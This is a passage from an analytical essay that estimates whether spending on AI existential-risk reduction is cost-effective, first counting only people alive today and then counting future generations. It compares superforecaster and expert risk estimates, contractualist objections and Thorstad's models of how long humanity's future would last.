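| Engineered pandemics | $250 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk, which gives $104,000; he then assumed the work is about 100 times cheaper | $1,000 |
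| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion | $1,250 |

Lifland estimated that global health charities save a life for $4,500, and that animal welfare work does the equivalent of saving one human life for roughly $450, a figure that depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts. On these numbers, AI safety is 12 times as cost-effective as global health. He still called the options approximately equal, because such rough estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. This rough equality is the basis for his claim that prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people.

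Lifland's cost estimate for AI safety is inversely proportional to the baseline risk, which he took from Ord. At a 1% baseline, the estimate rises from $375 to $3,750. At 0.75% it reaches $5,000, and AI safety loses its advantage over global health. On Lifland's estimate, Nanda's 1% is therefore only slightly above the threshold.

The estimates in the other two rows are weaker. Lifland said he gave nuclear risk the same tractability as pandemics, but the $25 billion he used is a tenth of the published pandemic figure and about ten times the pandemic figure implied by his own estimate of $1,000 per life. Using either pandemic figure consistently would put nuclear work at $12,500 or $120 per life, so the ranking of nuclear war against AI is close to a guess.

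Lifland included nuclear war because a present-person view gives little reason to prefer preventing extinction to preventing a disaster that kills 5 billion people. One person who replied expected most deaths from catastrophes to come from events that leave survivors, since smaller disasters are usually much more common than larger ones, and wanted stronger evidence that AI was an exception. Another pointed out that work against the worst disasters often prevents lesser ones. Research on vaccine platforms helped against Covid-19, and one study estimated that the vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths. Counting such benefits strengthens the case for pandemic work based on present lives, but the same person was less confident that it adds much to the case for AI safety work.

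Alexander replied that ordinary people would not compare costs per life before choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He added that he himself gives extinction priority because he feels that the end of the human race would be worse than many billions of deaths. Lifland answered that people who make the short-term case should say so if much of their concern comes from this extra badness. On the present-person view, this extra badness counts for little or nothing, so it cannot help an AI project pass the donor's test.

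### Lewis's cost per year of life

Gregory Lewis did the calculation four years earlier in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), using years of life instead of lives. He started from 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, so extinction tomorrow would destroy 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. Spending $1 billion this year would then lower this year's risk by one in a million and save about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 per year of life.

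Lewis then replaced the fixed inputs with ranges and ran a simulation. The cost per year of life was between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Like the mean of NunoSempere's estimates, this mean overstates the cost for a funder with a fixed budget. The same simulation gave an expected benefit of about 330,000 years of life for $1 billion, or $3,000 per year.

A malaria charity still buys years of life far more cheaply. If it saves a small child for $5,000 and the child lives another 60 years, each year costs about $83, or one thirty-sixth as much. Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, reducing extinction risk was a good buy, better than additional healthcare spending in rich countries, but probably not the best. He thought people who believed the risk was higher, or easier to reduce, might reasonably rank reducing it first.

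Lewis's inputs imply a price of $100 billion per basis point of risk removed, and Lifland's imply $300 million. A factor of ten comes from Lifland's baseline risk, which was ten times as high. The remaining factor of 33 comes from the cost of removing a hundredth of the risk, which was $100 billion for Lewis (a century at $1 billion a year) and $3 billion for Lifland. A commenter on Lewis's post assumed a cost of $1 billion and a 10% risk over 50 years, and got $125 per life.

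At the break-even price, a donor could pay up to $40 billion to remove a hundredth of the risk if the baseline is 10%, since that removes ten basis points. If the baseline is 1%, the limit is $4 billion. The $1 billion and $3 billion estimates are below both limits, and Lewis's $100 billion is above both. Lewis took his figure from a study of biological risks and thought it conservative, but nobody has measured the equivalent cost for AI.

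### Adjusting for age and date

Counting lives rather than years of life favours AI safety, because malaria kills mostly children under five, who lose more years than the average victim of an extinction would. Bostrom estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, two thirds of the 60 years assumed for a child saved from malaria. If a donor values years of life, the break-even price for preventing an immediate extinction falls from $4 billion to $2.7 billion per basis point of risk.

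The price falls further if the catastrophe comes later. The table uses the rough assumption made earlier that today's population dies at a steady rate over 80 years.

| Year of the extinction prevented | Most a donor should pay per basis point |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.7 billion |
| 2036 | $2.0 billion |
| 2050 | $1.3 billion |
| 2075 | $400 million |
| 2095 | $50 million |

For a reduction spread evenly over the years to 2100, the limit is about $1 billion, a quarter of the unadjusted price. If removing a hundredth of the risk costs $3 billion, as Lifland assumed, the baseline risk needed to break even rises from 0.75% to about 3%. Nanda's 1% risk would no longer justify the spending, whatever its timing, because removing a basis point would cost $3 billion and be worth at most $2.7 billion.

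Some donors think that saving a 40-year-old is as good as saving a baby. They can ignore the number of years each person would lose, but they still have to account for people who will die of other causes before a catastrophe. For these donors, the limit for a reduction in risk spread evenly to 2100 is about $2.1 billion.

The correction for dates also depends on which people count. Lewis describes a wider person-affecting view that includes everyone who will exist whatever the donor does, so a bomb set to explode in 1,000 years still harms its victims. On that view, a catastrophe in 2095 is nearly as bad as one today. A reader replied that small changes now alter who is conceived later, so the view would include almost no one who has not yet been conceived. To include future people, the wider view therefore has to count how many people will exist rather than which ones, which takes it some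 way from the present-person view.

The estimate for malaria nets needs a few smaller corrections. A child saved from malaria could still die in an AI catastrophe, which lowers the value of saving her by less than 10% if the risk is 10%. Some children who will sleep under a net bought today are not yet born, so the strictest present-person view would leave them out. If AI goes well and people live for many centuries, as Bostrom thinks possible, the child and the 40-year-old would both gain so many years that their age difference would hardly matter.

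### When small chances do not add up

All of these calculations add up tiny reductions in risk across 8 billion people, which some moral theories do not allow. The best developed of these theories is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (the narrow sense of the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. On his view, when we choose between helping one person and helping many, we compare the one person's claim with each of the others' claims separately, without adding those claims together.

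In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Stopping the shocks would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. However many millions are watching, no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's, so we should help him.

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, extends this reasoning to risks of death. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and we can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Removing the others' risk would save two lives in expectation, and removing Amy's would save half a life, but a contractualist would probably help Amy because her claim is much stronger than any one of theirs. By the same reasoning, a charity that greatly lowers the risk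 for a few poor people should come before one that lowers everyone's risk very slightly.

By GiveWell's figures, malaria medicine costs about $7 per child and $4,000 per life saved, so it lowers each child's risk of dying by about 1 in 570. A gift of $7 million protects a million children and saves 1,750 lives. The same gift to AI safety, at the break-even price of $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction, would save an expected 1,400 people alive today. But it would lower each person's risk by only 1 in 5.7 million, about a ten-thousandth of the reduction each child gets from the medicine.

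Fischer and his collaborator concede that AI safety would clearly come first if the risk were high enough and the project lowered it enough, but they doubt that most people hold such views. On the malaria figures, an AI programme would have to lower everyone's risk by about 18 basis points to match the medicine, which is impossible if the baseline risk is below 0.18%. Whether a programme meets this threshold also depends on how it is defined. At $4 billion per basis point, a $70 billion effort would lower the risk by about 18 basis points, but a $7 million gift towards it would achieve far less, and the theory does not specify whether a donor has to justify the whole effort or only the gift.

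Several readers thought the argument also led to implausible conclusions. One imagined Mary, who will certainly die of a rare disease unless someone spends $1 billion on a cure. A contractualist should apparently ask 330 million Americans for $3 each to save her, since each would barely miss the money. But $3 is also close to the price of a mosquito net, and each net only slightly lowers someone's risk of dying. Contractualism would then imply saving Mary rather than buying nets that could save tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

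Another reader described two missiles, one certain to kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other certain to kill 1,000 unknown people somewhere in the world's large cities. If we can stop only one, the theory implies that we should save Bob, because each city dweller's risk is small, though most people would save the 1,000.

Fischer accepted that this was a bad result, though not bad enough to abandon the theory, and suggested two ways to avoid ranking Mary above the nets. A donor could apply the theory only to the options she is seriously considering, which would usually leave Mary out. She could also treat all risks of death as comparable, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. The second approach also undermines the objection to AI safety, because the small reductions in everyone's risk of extinction would then add up too.

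Fischer's stated aim was more modest than his paper's title suggests. He thinks every moral theory has serious flaws and prefers to look for actions that several of them support. He argues that anyone who gives contractualism some weight should probably not put all their money into reducing existential risk, even if they estimate that it saves more lives per dollar.

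## A worked test with superforecasters' estimates

The newest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction is the 2022 tournament's median of 0.38% by 2100. Superforecasters have since updated their estimates for the wider category of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round.

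| AI kills at least 10% of people | Superforecasters 2022 | Superforecasters 2026 | Experts 2022 | Experts 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

The two surveys did not have all the same respondents, so small changes mean little. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, but their figure for 2100 rose by only an eighth. The experts' figure for 2100 fell by more than half, and the gap between the groups for that year shrank from nearly sixfold to twofold.

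If the superforecasters' extinction estimate had risen in the same proportion as their catastrophe estimate, it would now be about 0.43%. The earlier rough update suggested 0.5% to 0.8%, but it assumed that they had changed their minds only about the pace of AI, not about its dangers. The verdicts below are the same at 0.38% and 0.43%, so the tests use the published figure of 0.38%.

The 0.38% may still understate the baseline risk, which should exclude the effect of the proposed spending. A commenter under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters must already expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, the risk without new safety measures is higher than their forecasts, but nobody has estimated by how much.

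### When the risk falls

Jones's model of optimal spending covers a risk that arrives once, about ten years from now, so we need the share of the 0.38% that falls in the next decade. If the risk is spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, it is 0.38% ÷ 7.4, or about 0.051% a decade.

In Jones's model, the first dollar of safety spending is worth $4.23 at a 1% risk, and its value is proportional to the risk. At a 0.051% risk it is worth $0.22, so the best choice is to spend nothing. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of 0.24%, almost five times as high.

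If the whole 0.38% falls within ten years, the ratio is 4.23 × 0.38 = 1.61, and the best share of GDP, *s*, satisfies

**2^(10*s*) = 1.61 × (1 − *s*)²**

Both sides equal about 1.44 when *s* is 5.3%, which for the United States is roughly $1.5 trillion a year. The same probability therefore justifies either no spending or a budget larger than that of any existing federal programme for preventing deaths, depending only on the date.

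The larger answer comes from the units error described earlier, which sets ten years of benefit against one year of cost. Each person would give up 5.3% of $85,000 for ten years, or about $45,000, to lower the risk from 0.38% to about 0.32%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $5,800 per person. Correcting the error lowers the ratio from 1.61 to 0.16, and the model's optimal spending is then zero whether the risk is spread over the century or concentrated in a decade.

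In 2022, superforecasters gave a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, so they did not expect the risk to be spread evenly over time. Their estimates put only about 0.009% in the decade to 2036. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their inputs imply transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would not arrive until around 2090.

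Superforecasters' 2026 forecasts suggest that the risk comes earlier. They give a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and about 0.33 percentage points of that fall by 2036 if the risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly. That is 14% of the total, close to the 13.5% expected if the risk were spread evenly through 2100. If extinction has similar timing to lesser catastrophes, 0.05% a decade is a fair reading of what superforecasters now believe, and the 0.009% figure is out of date.

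### Public budgets of $10 billion and $400 billion

We can test a particular budget with Shulman and Thornley's method. Lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $231 billion at their cautious value of $7 million per life. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years gives $117 billion, of which 80%, or $94 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The earlier figure of $52 billion was lower because Shulman and Thornley consider a catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, while extinction kills everyone.

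Dividing each budget by $94 billion gives the risk reduction, in basis points, at which it breaks even. A $10 billion programme breaks even at 0.11 basis points, or about 2% of the 5.1 basis points that fall in a decade if the risk is spread evenly over time. A $400 billion programme devoted to AI alone breaks even at 4.3 basis points, or 83% of the decade's risk. If the catastrophe killed only 5 billion people, the $10 billion programme would have to remove 4% of the risk to break even, and the $400 billion programme would cost more than it was worth even if it removed all of the risk.

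This calculation counts only deaths prevented within the decade. That suits testing and monitoring, which protect people only while the funding lasts. Research results can also lower the risk in later decades, and most of the risk that the superforecasters estimated in 2022 falls after 2050. To include those years, we can multiply each year's share of the risk by the number of today's Americans still alive, then discount the result back to 2026. The table assumes, as before, that today's population dies at a steady pace over 80 years.

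| Risk counted | Share $10 billion must remove | Share $400 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Next decade only, even spread | 2% | 83% |
| Next decade only, 2022 dates | 12% | more than all of it |
| All years to 2100, 2022 dates, lasting effect | 2% | 81% |

In the last row, removing the whole 0.38% risk would be worth about $490 billion. Half of that value comes from the years before 2050, which contain only 8% of the risk, because discounting and ordinary deaths reduce the value of preventing a later catastrophe.

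The $10 billion programme passes the test on fairly modest assumptions. If every billion worked as well as the first, Greaves and MacAskill's illustrative price of $1 billion per 1% of the risk implies that the programme would remove 10% of the risk. Lifland's price of $3 billion implies about 3%, which passes in two of the three rows. Lewis's price of $100 billion implies 0.1%, which fails in all three.

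On the cautious values, the $400 billion programme would have to remove four fifths of the risk to justify its cost, and nobody claims that any budget could do that. The health department's current figures start at $14.1 million per life and rise over time. With these figures, and if the effects last, removing the whole risk would be worth $1.3 trillion to present Americans at a 7% discount rate and $3.9 trillion at 3%. The programme would then have to remove 31% or 10% of the risk, respectively. The case against a very large budget therefore depends on the government's discount rate as well as on the 0.38% estimate.

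### What a donor should pay

Removing 1% of a 0.38% risk lowers it by 0.38 basis points and saves about 300,000 lives in expectation, if everyone alive today is still alive when the catastrophe would have happened. At $5,000 per life, that is worth $1.5 billion to a donor who could otherwise give to global health.

Leaving out people who will have died before the catastrophe roughly halves the value. With an even spread, about 54% of today's people would still be alive when the average catastrophe struck, so the programme saves 163,000 people, worth $820 million. With the superforecasters' 2022 dates, it saves 128,000, worth $640 million. A donor who counts years of life rather than lives would pay at most $370 million with an even spread and $230 million with the 2022 dates.

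At Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for each 1% of the risk removed, the project passes before the correction for dates and fails after it. At Lifland's $3 billion, it fails in every version. Lifland's estimate favoured AI safety because he started from a 10% risk, 26 times the superforecasters' figure.

If the superforecasters' estimate is right, the $1.85 billion that donors expect to commit in 2026 would have to remove 2% to 3% of all the extinction risk to 2100 to do as much for present people as GiveWell's charities would. By the same standard, ten years of spending at that level would have to remove more than a fifth of the risk.

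### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Extinction accounts for only part of the expected deaths. Subtracting the 2022 extinction figure from the 2026 catastrophe figure leaves about a 2% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that some people survive. This estimate is rough because both figures are medians and they come from different surveys. About 0.33 percentage points of that 2% fall in the next ten years.

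If each lesser catastrophe kills the minimum 10% of people, such catastrophes account for about 9 million expected deaths among people alive today. The 0.38% extinction risk accounts for 13 million, using the dates forecast in 2022. The two would be equal if lesser catastrophes killed 14% of people on average, and the superforecasters' definition includes death tolls far above that. Lesser catastrophes therefore matter about as much as extinction for people alive today, though calculations usually leave them out.

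At the minimum death toll, a basis point of this risk is worth a tenth as much as a basis point of extinction risk, or $9.4 billion in public money. To justify its cost, the $10 billion programme has to remove 1.1 of the decade's 33 basis points, or about 3% of the risk. The $400 billion programme would have to remove 43 basis points, which is more than the decade's total. If the average death toll were 30%, it would have to remove 14 basis points, or 44% of the decade's risk.

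A donor should pay up to $470 million to remove 1% of the risk of lesser catastrophes, assuming each has the minimum death toll. If the same programme also removed 1% of the extinction risk, the total would be between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion, just above Greaves and MacAskill's price. Work that stops terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen would probably reduce both risks, while work on whether a superintelligent system would seize power does less to prevent the smaller disasters.

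Rapid AI progress would raise all these figures. Insider.gr reports that both groups roughly doubled their estimates when asked to assume rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a fivefold increase for experts, which is larger because it compares rapid progress with slow progress.

### The same tests at 3%

The AI experts' 2022 median estimate for extinction was 3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a similar figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users' mean estimate of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about 3 points from AI. The paper also includes a scenario, "Nothing Ever Changes", based on the superforecasters' 0.38%.

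A 3% risk spread evenly is 0.41% a decade. That is slightly more than the 0.38% the superforecasters gave for the rest of the century, so the results are close to those for a 0.38% risk concentrated in ten years. The $10 billion programme has to remove 0.3% of the decade's risk and the $400 billion programme 11%. Optimal spending is 6% of GDP a year in Jones's published model and still zero in the corrected version.

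In the corrected model, spending is worthwhile only if the whole 3% risk falls within ten years. The ratio is then 1.27, and the best share to spend is 2.7% of GDP, or about $760 billion a year for the United States. The uncorrected model gives 27% of GDP.

For a donor, removing 1% of the 3% risk is worth about $6.5 billion after correcting for people who will have died. That is more than both Greaves and MacAskill's price and Lifland's. A donor who counts years of life would pay up to $2.9 billion, slightly less than Lifland's price. Lewis's $100 billion is far more than either amount.

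### Averaging forecasts that disagree

Most people who look at these numbers do not fully believe either group. Someone who is 90% confident in 0.38% and thinks there is a 10% chance that the right figure is 10% should use

**0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.34%**

Of 1,000 worlds where she has this mixture of evidence, 900 have a 0.38% risk of extinction and 100 have a 10% risk, so she should expect about 13 extinctions. Ten of those come from the 100 dangerous worlds, so about three quarters of her estimate comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong.

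Each extra percentage point of confidence in the higher estimate raises the average by about 0.1 percentage points. The average is 0.9% with 5% confidence in that estimate and 2.3% with 20%. It also depends on how catastrophe is defined. If the 10% is Ord's estimate, and only half of it is a risk of death, the average at 10% confidence falls to 0.84%.

Forecasters often combine estimates by methods other than a simple average. Samotsvety (2024) published six members' estimates for AI as a possible precursor of existential risk: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their simple average is 17.3%. Samotsvety reports 9.7%, which it calls a geometric mean of the probabilities, though the figure matches the geometric mean of the odds. Using the geometric mean of the odds in the 90–10 example gives 0.53% instead of 1.34%.

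A geometric mean makes sense when several people make noisy estimates of the same quantity, because it reduces the effect of one very high answer. But it is very sensitive to low answers, so one overconfident sceptic can greatly reduce the group's estimate. If the Samotsvety member who said 1% had said 0.01%, the simple average would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean of the odds would have fallen by about half, to 4.8%.

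The disagreement about AI seems to come more from two different accounts of the world than from noise. In the 2023 collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that neither side moved much towards the other after long discussion. If one of the two accounts is right and a decision-maker does not know which, the correct rule is a simple weighted average of their probabilities. The superforecasters had already heard the experts' arguments when they made their final forecasts, so the 10% should be her probability that the superforecasters are wrong even after hearing those arguments.

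Some writers object to using any of these numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, argues that no validated method produces them, and that a government that restricts people or imposes large costs must be able to explain its reasons to the public. The essay supports quantitative forecasting in general, and one of its two writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that the spread of predictions shows "we are clueless".

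This objection is strongest against the averaged figure, because the largest part of that figure comes from the estimate that is hardest to justify. It is weaker against the $10 billion programme, which passes the test on the superforecasters' estimate alone. It also doesn't help a government decide how much to spend, which the government must do even if it ignores the estimates.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) takes the median of estimates from four leading AI models. On 10 September, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is five times the superforecasters' 2.4%. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July, but a benchmark can only score questions that already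 have answers. Giving the AI forecasts some weight alongside the superforecasters' raises the average, but there is as little evidence that AI models are accurate over 75 years as there is for people.

If the programme works better under one forecast than another, the decision-maker should estimate the risk reduction separately for each forecast and then average the reductions, rather than averaging only the baseline risk. A programme that removes 1% of the risk whichever forecast is right has an expected reduction of 1.34 basis points. If it works only where the risk is 0.38%, because a 10% risk would mean that the problem is too hard for it, the expected reduction is 0.34 basis points. If it works only where the risk is 10%, the expected reduction is 1.0 basis point.

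She should also average the risk estimates before applying a test. The $400 billion programme would need to remove about 3% of the decade's risk if that risk is 10%, and 83% if it is 0.38%. If she tested each estimate separately and took a vote weighted by her confidence in each, she would reject the programme nine to one. At the averaged risk of 1.34%, the programme would need to remove 24%, which is demanding but possible.

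### Verdicts

The table applies each test to six versions of the risk, counting only people alive today. It spreads the risk evenly to 2100 unless the row gives other dates. The public columns use Shulman and Thornley's cautious values and count only the next decade's risk. The donor column leaves out people who will have died of other causes.

| Input | Jones's model, as published | $10 billion of public money | $400 billion of public money, all on AI | Most a donor should pay to remove 1% of the risk |
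|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% extinction, even spread | Spend nothing | Passes if it removes 2% | Fails unless it removes 83% | $820 million |
| 0.38% extinction, 2022 dates | Spend nothing | Doubtful, needs 12% | Fails | $640 million |
| 0.38% extinction, all within ten years | 5.3% of GDP a year | Passes at 0.3% | Possible, needs 11% | $1.4 billion |
| 2% lesser catastrophes, 10% killed, 2026 dates | Spend nothing | Passes if it removes 3% | Fails | $470 million |
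| 3% extinction (AI experts) | 6% of GDP a year | Passes at 0.3% | Possible, needs 11% | $6.5 billion |
| 1.34% extinction (weighted average) | Spend nothing | Passes at 0.6% | Doubtful, needs 24% | $2.9 billion |

The most robust conclusion from the superforecasters' figures is that a government can justify spending about $10 billion on AI safety. The row with the 2022 dates is an exception, but even there the required share falls from 12% to 2% if the work has lasting effects. The conclusion would change if safety work were as expensive as Lewis assumed.

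Small changes in the superforecasters' probability do not overturn the rejection of $400 billion, but a different discount rate could, and so could most of the risk falling within ten years. Jones's published results change completely with the date. With the units corrected, optimal spending in his model is zero in all six rows. That result assumes that removing a basis point of risk costs more than $1 trillion, so it cannot rule out cheaper programmes.

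The conclusion for the donor is the least robust. Estimates of the cost of removing 1% of the risk range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the most a donor should pay for this ranges from $470 million to $6.5 billion. If the test uses only the superforecasters' extinction estimate and excludes people who will have died by then, the gift fails even at a cost of $1 billion unless the danger is concentrated in the next ten years. It passes narrowly at that cost if the same work also prevents lesser catastrophes.

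## How much the long future adds to the case

A gift to AI safety that fails the test on the superforecasters' figures, when only living people count, may pass once future generations count too. The part of the case that depends on those generations is the longtermist residual. Finding it takes one number beyond the present-person benefit, the multiplier:

**multiplier = value of all the lives an extinction would cost ÷ value of the lives it would cost people now alive**

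The multiplier is 1 on the present-person view. If it is 3, removing a basis point of risk is worth three times as much, so a given sum breaks even at a third of the risk, and two thirds of the benefit comes from beyond present lives. If a proposal fails on present lives alone, the multiplier it needs to break even is its cost divided by its present-person benefit.

The earlier $100 million project saves 800 present lives, while GiveWell's charities would save 20,000 with the same money, so it needs a multiplier of 25 to match them. If a donor also counts one future generation as large as today's population, the multiplier is 2 and the project still falls short. If she counts 100 trillion future people, the multiplier is about 12,500, which is 500 times what the project needs, and nearly all of the benefit is residual.

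The multiplier applies only to extinction, because the survivors of a lesser disaster could repopulate the world. Based on the superforecasters' figures, lesser disasters account for about two fifths of the expected deaths among people now alive. Counting the far future adds much less to the case for preventing these disasters than to the case for preventing extinction.

### One more generation

In a modest version of his model, Jones adds a future population the size of today's. He values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because the newborn has about twice as long to live. Together the two groups are worth three times as much as the present generation alone. The example ignores the possibility that AI would make future people richer or longer-lived.

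| Result in Jones's published model | Present people only | One future generation added |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending at a 1% risk, share of GDP | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| Risk that remains after that spending | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Average best spending across the simulations | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| Simulations in which the best amount is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% |

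The value at stake triples, but the best budget less than doubles because returns to spending diminish. The extra spending lowers the remaining risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Tripling the value affects the threshold more than the budget, lowering the risk at which the first dollar breaks even from 0.24% to 0.08%. Jones's 29.5% fits a multiplier of about 3.7 rather than 3, apparently because present people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and newborns will not. That multiplier would put the threshold at 0.065%. The superforecasters' 0.051% a decade is below both thresholds, so the best amount to spend is still zero.

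Correcting the units error in the model raises all these thresholds tenfold. At a 1% risk, adding the future generation then raises the best budget from zero to 3–5% of GDP. At the superforecasters' risk, the multiplier must be about 46 in the corrected model, which is equivalent to roughly 20 future generations at Jones's valuation.

### Trillions of people

Longtermists usually count far more people than Jones does. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) discusses a scenario that Bostrom calls conservative, in which Earth's population is one billion for another billion years. That makes 10 million billion lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

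The table shows how such numbers change the threshold for a $1 billion gift that removes 1% of the risk, assuming $5,000 per life and no correction for dates.

| Who counts | Multiplier | Baseline risk at which the gift breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1 | 1 in 400 |
| Jones's extra generation | 3 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 80 billion people, about ten generations | 10 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100 trillion (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure) | 12,500 | 1 in 5 million |
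| 10 million billion (Bostrom's conservative scenario) | 1.25 million | 1 in 500 million |

With the last two multipliers, the gift passes the test on every forecaster's estimate of AI risk, even the superforecasters' one in a million for extinction by 2030. The test therefore rules out only proposals that do nothing or do harm. The multiplier applies to harm as well, so a programme that accidentally raises the risk looks 12,500 times worse.

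### How long the future would last

These population estimates rest on the assumption that humanity, having survived AI, also survives every other threat. Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward* without relying on unusual moral views. He grants that future people count fully but questions how many there would be.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The higher the risk, the lower the expected value of the centuries after an escape from extinction. At a risk of 20% a century, the world's future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with almost a thousand at 0.1%.

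In the model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the risk is. Halving a 20% risk prevents more probability of catastrophe than halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is shorter, so the two are worth the same. Removing one percentage point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

If we treat *v* as roughly the value of the people alive now, the multiplier in this model is 1 ÷ *r*. When *r* is 20% a century, the multiplier is 5, which is close to Jones's modest case and far below 12,500. When *r* is 1%, it is 100.

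Many people who think the present risk is high also think that it will not last. On this view, which writers call the time of perils, humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, and will be much safer once it has learned. Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries at risk *r* each, and the risk then falls to *q*. Thorstad's formula for removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is

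**f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v × (1 − q) ÷ q**

The first part is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed one century's worth. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future.

For example, suppose the risk is 20% this century and next, then 0.1% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.036 centuries, from the two dangerous centuries and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries, from the time after them. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for this case, but his formula and table give 16, and 160 belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.) Counting only present lives, the action would be worth 0.02 centuries, because it lowers this century's risk by two percentage points. Counting the long future therefore multiplies its value by about 800.

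The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal to get through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad sets the dangerous risk at 20% because he is addressing pessimists. His formula gives very different results with the superforecasters' figure for AI.

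| How long the danger lasts | Multiplier if the risk is 20% a century | Multiplier if the risk is 0.38% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 800 | 1,000 |
| 20 centuries | 19 | 950 |
| 50 centuries | 5 | 880 |

Both columns assume that the risk later falls to 0.1% a century. If the danger persists instead, the long future can add almost nothing to the case for someone with the higher estimate, but they rarely need it because the benefits to people alive today already justify large spending. Someone with the lower estimate needs the long future to make the case, and under the formula it keeps most of its value. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad says he does not think existential risk is very high. Under his own model, lower risk means a longer future, but he also doubts that the work donors fund achieves much and suggests that preventing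 malaria may do more good.

The second column could still be far too generous, because 0.38% covers AI alone and other dangers also shorten the future. Thorstad illustrates this with a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1%. On one of their estimates of that risk, the programme saves a year of life for $18 to $50. When Thorstad counts only the effect on this century's risk and adds the other threats to humanity, the cost rises to $1,800 to $5,000 if the total risk is 1% a century, and $35,000 to $100,000 if it is 20%. He puts the benchmark for global health at about $100 per year of life.

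Thorstad also gives reasons to doubt that the risk will fall soon. Better technology created the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow people to Mars. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do on cleaner air, but each country gains only a fraction of the benefit and would prefer others to pay.

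Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself could end the dangerous period by helping one authority control the other risks. Growth also raises the multiplier, from 5 to 25 at a 20% risk if each century is more valuable than the last by a fixed amount.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that even a constant risk may be much lower than Thorstad supposes. The economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is a common choice, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks it is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same expected future, and this is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%. The reply also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will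 survive for a billion years or that it will not.

### How long our influence would last

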